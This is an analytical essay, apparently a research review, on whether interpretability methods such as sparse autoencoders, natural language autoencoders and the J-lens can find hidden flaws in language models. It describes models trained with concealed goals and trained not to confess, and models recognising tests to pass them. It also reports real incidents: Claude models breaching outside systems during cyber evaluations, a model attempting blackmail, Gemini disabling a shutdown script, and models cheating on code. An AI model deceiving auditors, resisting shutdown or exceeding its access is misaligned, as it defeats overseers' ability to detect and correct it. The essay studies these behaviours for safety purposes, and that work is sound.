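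*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers have the same problem and some worse ones. It collects cases in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, 300 film reviews were run through a randomised copy of BERT. Several patterns in the activations appeared to track whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

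Correcting for the number of tests would remove the chance patterns but not the probe's success, because a random network still passes on information about the words.

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure mistakes. The quality of an explanation is then

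error = average difference between the explanation's answers and the network's answers

They would also report the uncertainty of the estimate and compare it with explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. This need not take much computation. The probability that a trained network outscores all of 20 randomised ones by chance alone is 1/21, just under 5 per cent. For many questions, researchers need only scramble one block of the network or shuffle the labels, with no retraining.

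Méloux's team found that several incompatible explanations can fit a tiny network equally well. Random controls don't help researchers choose between them, and neither does more data of the same kind. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and designing new interventions for which those explanations predict different results. Researchers could still pick questions that suit a favourite explanation, as the paper acknowledges, and it recommends only that they publish their choice.

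Many of the field's better methods, including control tasks for probes, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This weakens the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. A more serious problem is that the paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. The exemption is sensible in principle, but researchers can call almost any striking demonstration exploratory after someone fails to repeat it.

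### What psychology changed

Many published findings in psychology failed to replicate in the 2010s. In response, some psychologists began to preregister studies, which means stating the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting data. Some journals introduced registered reports, where editors decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Researchers also used larger samples and corrected for multiple tests.

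Interpretability has adopted few of psychology's reforms. Preregistration remains rare, and registered reports seem to be almost unknown. Large samples of text are easy to collect, but a study of a circuit in one trained network still has a sample of one network, however many sentences it tests. Random controls have spread furthest, and they entered the field through the saliency debate's tests on scrambled networks rather than through psychology.

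Disclosure has become more formal. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors state in a checklist whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers "Yes", with one sentence of justification. The conference requires some reasonable way to reproduce the results, but does not require authors to release their code.

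Rerunning the code is more informative, and AI agents are making it easier. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that repeats interpretability experiments, including some by other AI agents. In one case, a circuit's reported score was 0.66, but all three reruns gave about 0.72. The new score was better, so the original was not exaggerated, but the report did not contain enough information to reproduce it. Other attempts failed because of missing software packages or mismatched components.

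*Mechanist* (2026) goes further by giving AI systems only the central claim of a recent paper and leaving them to design the experiment. Its trial used 16 papers to grade the systems' work, not to audit the papers' claims. Auditing those claims would be the closest thing yet to psychology's large replication projects.

### Corrections that don't reach the paper

Researchers can publish negative results quickly in forum posts and on company websites. Google DeepMind's team could report its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders without persuading a journal that they were worth publishing. Causal scrubbing might have taken much longer to appear in a journal, and Shlegeris's doubts about it might not have appeared at all.

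A forum post that contradicts a paper changes nothing on the paper itself. Journals mark retracted articles, and Retraction Watch has made its database part of Crossref, which registers scholarly articles, to help other services show a warning. Nothing similar links a forum post to an older paper unless an author adds a note to the paper. A self-published correction can also be incomplete. The introduction to Redwood's detailed results on induction heads gives the final score as 89 per cent, while the experiment at the end gives 86.

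Barez and colleagues mention a 2026 call for a shared platform to track and audit claims across papers. They also complain that researchers seldom report how well their results reproduce. Without such a platform, the record is public but scattered, and people who follow the forums know much more about its weak points than people who read the papers. Funders are more likely to read the papers than the forums.

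## Do these methods find hidden problems in AI models?

To test whether a method finds hidden problems, researchers need a model with a known flaw. They can create one for an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a flaw and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. If the teams have different tools, comparing their results also shows which tools help.

### The first game

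In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret aim of getting high scores from reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents they had written about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate and scoring answers lower for advising people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why.

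Three of the four teams investigating the model had its weights and training data, and all three found its secret aim. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

The successful teams could also search the training data, which described the biases in plain English, so their success is weaker evidence for internal methods than it looks. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents, some of which had a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the agents with an SAE succeeded when its training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. The SAE may therefore have been little more than an indirect way to search those documents.

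### Fifty-six planted flaws

Testing tools on one flawed model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 flaws. The flaws included constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests and faked solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each flaw in some models with documents that described it and in others with conversations that demonstrated it. They also used a milder and a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

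Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as the auditor, investigating every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Flaw identified (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Varied samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2 |
| Varied openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6 |
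| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. In each, another model writes many varied prompts, which the auditor tended not to do itself. The five internal tools included SAEs, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. These five raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the stronger training.

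With an SAE, the auditor found one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped find this. When the researchers had that model write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the flaw.

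Some of the weak results may be due to the auditor, Haiku 4.5. When it examined a model that cheated on competitive programming problems, the SAE showed features for the format of such problems, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have followed up on this clue.

Internal tools should have the greatest advantage when a model won't explain itself, but in AuditBench the current tools did worst on the models that were best at not confessing. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models that follow hidden decision rules, separates models that explain their choices faithfully from those that mislead or give no explanation. It reports that prompting did at least as well as every internal method when the explanations were faithful.

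### Turning activations into sentences

Most internal tools return numbers or lists of words, which the auditor has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, returns sentences. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between its answer and the original. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller distance. Fraser-Taliente's team scored the result as

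quality = 1 − error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the quality is 0.7. The team's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training rewards descriptions for being useful to the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbaliser began with ordinary English. Most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the descriptions rather than in a private code between the two models, such as one based on sentence order, because shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly.

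Some causal evidence also supports the descriptions. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a line rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although only about half the attempts worked properly.

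A more serious problem is that NLAs make things up. For a passage about Korean history, an NLA named a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false statements were common and did not become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that appeared at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. However, they could check only claims about the text the model was reading. Auditors mostly want to know what the model is planning or suspects, and they have no text to check those claims against.

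### The first game again

The same team tried an NLA on the model that secretly pleased reward models, training both the NLA and a new SAE on general text without the invented Oxford documents. AI agents with the NLA could discover the model's aim even when they couldn't search the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The technology site Noqta puts the success rate at 12 to 15 per cent with NLAs, against less than 3 per cent for the baselines. At 12 per cent, twenty independent investigations would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to tell the correct report from the wrong ones.

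The researchers also had advantages that a real auditor would lack. They trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward models behind them. The verbaliser was a copy of the flawed model, so it had learned from the Oxford documents itself and might have drawn on that knowledge instead of the activation. Hewitt and Liang's worry about probes is much more serious here, because a verbaliser is an entire language model. The source of the information matters to anyone who claims to be reading an activation, though not to an auditor who only wants a lead.

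Text search, the least resource-intensive tool, also did well. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, the agents often found these documents almost at once, and NLAs added nothing.

### Problems nobody planted

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the user's only obvious cue for Russian was the word "vodka", but the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to be persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker.

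This suggested that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and the researchers searched for such examples and found them. In Lakatos's terms, this is a good novel prediction, because nobody had seen these examples before the descriptions suggested looking for them. It is also the best case here of an internal method explaining a flaw that nobody had planted. But the flaw was obvious to anyone who read the answers, and an engineer might have found the cause by searching the training data for mismatched languages.

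The team also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

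A verbaliser might report suspicion because it recognises the format of a well-known exam, even if the model had drawn no conclusion from that format. To check, the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same every time, though several differences were small enough to be chance. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing also moved the measure in the expected direction. These results make the measure a plausible way to compare tests, but a figure of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model suspected a test a fifth of the time.

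### Words the model is ready to say

An NLA may write about 500 tokens for one activation, which makes it too expensive for long transcripts. The J-lens is much cheaper to apply and returns a ranked list of single words. To build it, researchers calculate how a small change to each number in the residual stream at one layer would change the stream at the last layer, at the same position and all later ones. They average these rates of change over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. For an activation *h*, the lens then gives

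word scores = softmax(W × normalised(J*h*))

where W is the table the model itself uses to turn the final stream into scores for tokens. Averaging removes what an activation does in one particular sentence and keeps what it generally disposes the model to say.

Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposes that these words show the contents of a small internal workspace, whose concepts a model can report and reason with. The idea comes from a theory of how the brain makes information available to many processes at once. While a Claude model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at a time. Anthropic published three outside commentaries on the paper, including one by Neel Nanda that contains an independent replication of some of its findings on an openly available model.

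The workspace account also led to an unusual prediction. If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to say, then teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to comment. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it to respond with a reflection on ethical principles. Its behaviour in uninterrupted tasks improved, although they had not trained that behaviour directly, and removing the new concepts from its activations undid most of the improvement. Training on ethical text might improve behaviour for other reasons, but it isn't obvious that removing these concepts would then have the same effect.

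The most informative experiment for auditing is a blackmail test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed partly because it suspected it was being tested. When the researchers used the lens to suppress that suspicion, blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13 in 180. If the edit had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the edited runs would be less than 1 in 8,000. The model still didn't attempt blackmail in the other 167 edited runs, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on suspecting a test.

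Reading the model's reasoning would have been enough to discover that it suspected a test, because it openly called the scenario one in 71 per cent of the unedited runs. The lens added evidence that this suspicion affected the model's behaviour. Someone without access to the activations could have looked for the same effect by making the scenario more realistic, though that might also change the behaviour for other reasons.

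The lens also picked up planted flaws. In the model built to give answers that reward models rate highly, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words even when someone asked for the product of 17 and 23. Neither word appeared in a normal version of the model. But the researchers knew to look for those two words. Most of the others were words like "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know what to look for might have missed the important ones.

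In another model, trained to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when it began to answer ordinary coding requests. The same words had appeared earlier in training, after the model was trained on documents about cheating but before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They might therefore reflect what the model had learned about cheating as much as an intention to cheat. The workspace paper also warns that a well-practised bad behaviour might not pass through the workspace.

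### A feature for bad characters

Also in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. They compared the model's features before and after such training and found one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Its activity also helped predict which models would be misaligned.

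That is a stronger result than finding a word on a list, because it links an internal feature to both causing and predicting a fault. It also suggests that the effects of narrow training spread because the model learns to play a kind of character as well as to write bad code. But the written reasoning of some misaligned models referred to a "bad boy persona", and the team could restore good behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples, which doesn't require an SAE.

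### Break-ins during testing

In 2026 Claude models broke into the real computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, describes three cases that the company found by reviewing transcripts.

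The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. Anthropic found a fourth incident in these missing transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

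Anthropic found the worst known failures of its models by searching text. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and notes that Anthropic had described the last two in earlier reports on its models. Evidence from inside the models might still help settle whether they believed they were in a simulation, since a transcript may be ambiguous about that. Text search also can't detect a plan that a model hasn't yet acted on or written about.

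### Who checks the auditors?

Anthropic developed NLAs and the J-lens and ran most of the tests of them described here. Several of its employees also worked on AuditBench, where internal tools did poorly, so in-house tests don't always make a method look good. But outsiders can't repeat an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 without access to its activations and training data.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes its models as of August, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument rests partly on the company's own alignment tests, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

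Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

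METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. METR's doubts mean that adding NLAs and similar tools to an audit has not yet made its reassuring conclusions convincing to outsiders. They don't show that any particular interpretability method failed, because they concern the whole assessment, including monitoring and behavioural tests.

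### Planted and natural flaws

Auditing games can measure a success rate because someone knows which flaws were planted. Nobody knows how many flaws a production model has, so the share an audit finds is unknown. The only available estimate comes from planted flaws, which may be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network's activations, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also finds it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

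The AuditBench results illustrate this worry. Internal tools went from helping modestly to hindering slightly when the researchers changed how they planted the same 14 flaws and how they trained the models to hide them. If results don't reliably carry over from one planted flaw to another, it is optimistic to expect them to carry over to flaws that nobody planted.

### Scoring the problems as Laudan would

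By Laudan's measure, internal methods have solved a few problems that matter to alignment researchers. Anthropic used them to find the faulty training data that caused the language switching. They also showed that a model behaved well in one test partly because it represented the situation as a possible test. Researchers also used them to find the reward-pleasing aim without access to the training data, but this result counts for less because the success rate was low.

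Simpler methods have solved many of the other problems at least as well. Auditors can find the hostility to AI regulation by prompting the model, and much of the suspicion in the blackmail test by reading its output. Internal methods get credit for solving these problems too, but they gain no advantage over their rivals. The model that favoured people from Anthropic is a true anomaly for internal tools, because prompting exposed the bias and they didn't. Probes are an exception, since they compete well with text monitors at detecting misuse, but misuse lies in the user's request rather than in a hidden flaw in the model.

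No method can yet show that a model has no serious hidden flaw. Under Laudan's rules, this doesn't count against interpretability in particular, because behavioural testing can't do it either. That is a fair way to compare the two, but a developer deciding whether to release a model still needs to know whether it has such a flaw.

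## Which programmes have earned continued investment for alignment?

Funders have to decide whether to continue this research before the record is complete. Between April 2025 and December 2026, some people who knew the record well wanted to cut spending on mechanistic interpretability, and others wanted to spend much more. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic stayed in the field but changed what they worked on.

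### Is the goal out of reach?

The best-known case for cutting back is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott. They argue that a trained model is a complex system, in which enormous numbers of parts affect each other weakly. Scientists rarely understand such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast rain by tracing molecules.

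They also doubt that an advanced model can be compressed into an explanation a person can keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If that much compression were possible, they suspect engineers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. An explanation that short would also leave out unusual cases, where dangerous behaviour often appears.

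Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and would plan on the assumption that the mechanistic approach will fail. Their evidence includes saliency maps, the BERT neuron with several meanings, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

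The argument from size is a much stronger objection to seeking a complete account of a model than to pursuing smaller aims. Researchers found out why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian without a complete account. But showing that a model has no hidden flaw requires covering the unusual cases, so the argument casts doubt on the promise that alignment researchers cared about most.

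The comparison with the weather is less damaging. Forecasters do use mechanisms, but their parts are masses of air, so the comparison favours studying larger parts rather than giving up on parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks works on this approach, which has much in common with probing and steering. In practice, their disagreement with many interpretability researchers is smaller than their paper's title suggests.

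### A race with the models

A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that companies should spend more on this research. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. He compared questioning a model that may be deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but you can't rely on them.

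Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He worried this might be too late, because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

The longer forecast is still undecided. Since he made it, Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into sentences, to audit a model before release, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported in May 2026. This is real progress towards a check-up, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods make the 2027 goal look optimistic. It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met that goal, because nobody knows how many problems a model has.

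The forecast has also held up for different reasons than Amodei gave. His optimism in 2025 came largely from SAEs and the circuits that researchers had begun to build from SAE features. The most useful tools since then, NLAs and the J-lens, don't need a dictionary of features. Amodei's reasons were therefore a poor guide to which methods would work, though an optimist could take this as a sign that the field keeps finding new ones.

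In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University defends the field more cautiously. He replies to those who think networks are impossible to understand that people built them, and that they are closed and deterministic. They should therefore be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Adam Shai had used the same point against the field, arguing that slow progress is harder to excuse when researchers can measure everything.

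Potts disputes the claim that the field has improved nothing. He says the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better versions of another type of language model. He also lists subjects that people once considered irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption, but he leaves out subjects that stayed irrelevant, which makes the list less persuasive.

On safety, though, Potts concedes that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits at any stage. If Potts had to assess a model's risks himself, he would rely on large-scale behavioural testing for now. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects those tests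 to start failing as the stakes rise.

### DeepMind turns to measurable tasks

A test did fail soon afterwards. In Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell unexpectedly to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the very simple method Anthropic's researchers used in response. They recorded the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and for one about talking to a real user, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

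This case impressed Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had been trying to reverse-engineer networks. The problem was urgent, and access to the activations helped to solve it without a detailed account of the network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team now chose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measured its progress on proxy tasks. Researchers can attempt a proxy task on today's models, and the results should indicate whether they are getting closer to the real goal. One example is finding a secret aim that another team has trained into a model.

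The team's experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. For the first half of 2024, the team worked on making SAEs reproduce activations more accurately, without knowing what a smaller error would make possible. It learned much more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks, where they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but poor at detecting concepts people could name in advance.

The new approach also allows researchers to work without examining activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Finding the same answer by studying its circuits in detail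 would probably have taken far longer.

Proxy tasks can also mislead, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges. A lie detector that reacts only when a model thinks "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every subtle lie. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, argues that work on improving a score will always crowd out work on understanding models. Its example is NLAs, which can invent a model's thoughts, and nobody can trace their statements to specific parts of an activation.

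The DeepMind team's best reply is that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model does something can derive a prediction that might be false and check it. This is close to what Lakatos wanted, and it suggests that measurement and understanding conflict only when people measure the wrong thing.

Another reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, least of all within ten years. The team partly agrees. It tries to get a clear signal on a new direction within two weeks, and accepts that this could cut off research that would have succeeded eventually. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they think some people should do it. They expect that researchers left alone will do too much of it because they enjoy it.

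### The argument for deep understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal the same month, mainly because deep understanding should generalise across models. Engineers who find by trial and error that a detector works on one model have little idea whether it will work on the next, but knowing why it works gives them a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

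This argument depends on universality more than the original circuits programme did, because an understanding of one model carries over to the next only if the two models have something in common. The mixed results on modular addition suggest that a general principle is more likely to carry over than a diagram of a specific circuit.

Simple tools also have trouble with new conditions, as Google's first probes for detecting cyberattacks did with very long prompts. The engineers repaired those probes because they understood the fault, but they only had to understand the probe, not the whole network. Gao's argument is therefore a good reason to look for explanations, but it doesn't show that they must be complete.

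### Anthropic and OpenAI

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. The team now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

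One reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate its own models. Some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was thinking at the time. The other main reason is that reading what models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

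In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, OpenAI names the interpretability startup Goodfire as one of four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI differs from an ordinary outside audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will analyse model internals for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. METR, by contrast, will set its own priorities within an agreed scope. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The arrangement shows that OpenAI wants the help, but it doesn't yet give outsiders a result to judge.

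OpenAI apparently wanted to acquire Goodfire, not just sign a contract with it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* connects the talks to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches. In September the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open models and data to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, and to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples. Such predictions would be very useful to a laboratory if they also worked on its largest models.

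### Is the shift a sign of degeneration?

DeepMind's team dropped its hardest unsolved problem after years of work, which is a bad sign for the attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks. Researchers can make their record look better by dropping a problem they have failed to solve. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

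But researchers can respond well to a programme that is going badly. Nanda's team published its disappointing results with SAEs and changed its approach, which is the kind of honesty Lakatos asked for. Lakatos also complained that Carnap's followers increasingly solved problems of their own making. That complaint applies less to the team's new work than to its old work, because many people outside interpretability want to know whether a model behaves well only during tests, while hardly any of them wanted a more accurate reconstruction of its activations.

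One could also say that the researchers have changed their goal, so Lakatos's criteria no longer apply. The DeepMind team comes close to this when it says its new approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability. If that is right, the new approach's successes don't count in favour of the old programme. For example, subtracting a vector from Claude's activations confirmed nothing about circuits, and a funder who credits mechanistic interpretability with that result has changed what they are judging partway through.

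The criteria still apply to the claims behind the new work. Anthropic's conclusion about Sonnet 4.5 assumes that the vector reduced the model's suspicion of a test, rather than just making it behave worse in general. Researchers can test this by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length, or by checking whether the original vector causes bad behaviour in ordinary conversations. The change of goal mainly affects Laudan's measure, because it changes which problems count and how much weight each one gets.

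The two laboratories' decisions are also different kinds of evidence. DeepMind's team changed direction partly because it was disappointed with its earlier work. Lindsey mostly cites new needs, which Anthropic could have had even if its research on circuits were going well. Still, Anthropic would have had less reason to change direction if it had expected that research to produce a reliable check-up by 2027.

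Both teams know about unpublished results, so their judgement deserves some weight. But it is evidence of what well-informed people think is worth doing at their companies, and they could be wrong. The two teams' judgements also aren't independent, because Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's post, and the post's main example was work by Lindsey's team. Others in the debate have interests too, since Goodfire sells interpretability and Hendrycks works on a competing approach.

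### How to divide the effort

Even if everyone agreed on which programme was most promising, that wouldn't mean everyone should work on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point in a 1990 paper, "The Division of Cognitive Labor". Each extra person on a programme usually adds less than the one before, so at some point the next person would do more good on a less promising rival. But if scientists all ask only which programme is better, they will all choose the same one.

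An invented example shows how this could apply to interpretability. Suppose there are ten teams. Each team on a practical programme has a 20 per cent chance of finding a monitoring method worth 10 units, and a second success adds nothing. Each team on an ambitious programme has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a general theory worth 50 units, and again one success is enough. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the expected value of *n* practical and *m* ambitious teams is

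10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 50 × (1 − 0.99ᵐ)

| Practical teams | Ambitious teams | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.93 |
| 8 | 2 | 9.32 |
| 7 | 3 | 9.39 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.17 |
| 0 | 10 | 4.78 |

The first practical team adds an expected 2 units of value, and the first ambitious team adds 0.5. But an eighth practical team matters only if the other seven fail, which happens 21 per cent of the time, so it adds about 0.42. An ambitious team is then the better choice, although it will almost certainly fail. The best division of ten teams is seven practical and three ambitious, with about a 3 per cent chance that at least one ambitious team succeeds.

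The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If each ambitious team has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, all ten teams should do practical work, and if the chance is 2 per cent, six should do ambitious work. Nobody can estimate the chance of finding a general theory of neural networks that precisely. So this shows that giving a minority share to a programme that will probably fail can make sense, but a funder can't use the example to decide how large the share should be.

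Time pressure affects the calculation in the same way. If the theory has only an even chance of arriving before people need it, its expected value halves, and the ambitious programme again receives no investment. Amodei's worry that powerful AI will arrive before good interpretability is therefore a reason to spend more on interpretability as a whole and to direct that spending to methods that could work soon. Someone who expects several decades of further development should give Gao's argument more weight.

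The division of effort is hard to measure. Wiblin put the field at hundreds of researchers in 2025, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. These rough figures fit the DeepMind team's view that too few people were doing such work. But that team was advising on where one more researcher should work, not on how the whole field should divide its effort, and Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. If academics copy both laboratories, the field could have too little ambitious research.

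Companies are less suited than universities and charities to funding work on a general theory. They have products to release and incidents to explain, and a general theory would benefit their competitors as much as it would them. Philanthropic money could do more good funding research that companies have reasons to neglect than adding to what they already do.

### What to fund now

Laudan distinguishes between accepting a programme and pursuing it. The distinction matters to funders, who can pay for work on a method without relying on its results. Probes that detect misuse have earned acceptance for that purpose, as one layer of a system with other checks. Companies have good commercial reasons to improve them, so alignment funders don't need to. Probes for deception need alignment funding more and deserve pursuit, especially in experiments that test whether a model uses the information the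 probe detects.

As visible reasoning declines, the case for methods that read activations gets stronger. Until now, reading a model's text has been the baseline these methods most often failed to beat. The DeepMind team understood Gemini's resistance to shutdown quickly because its written reasoning contained the explanation, which a future model might not write down. But a greater need for these methods doesn't make them more accurate, and NLAs still invent details.

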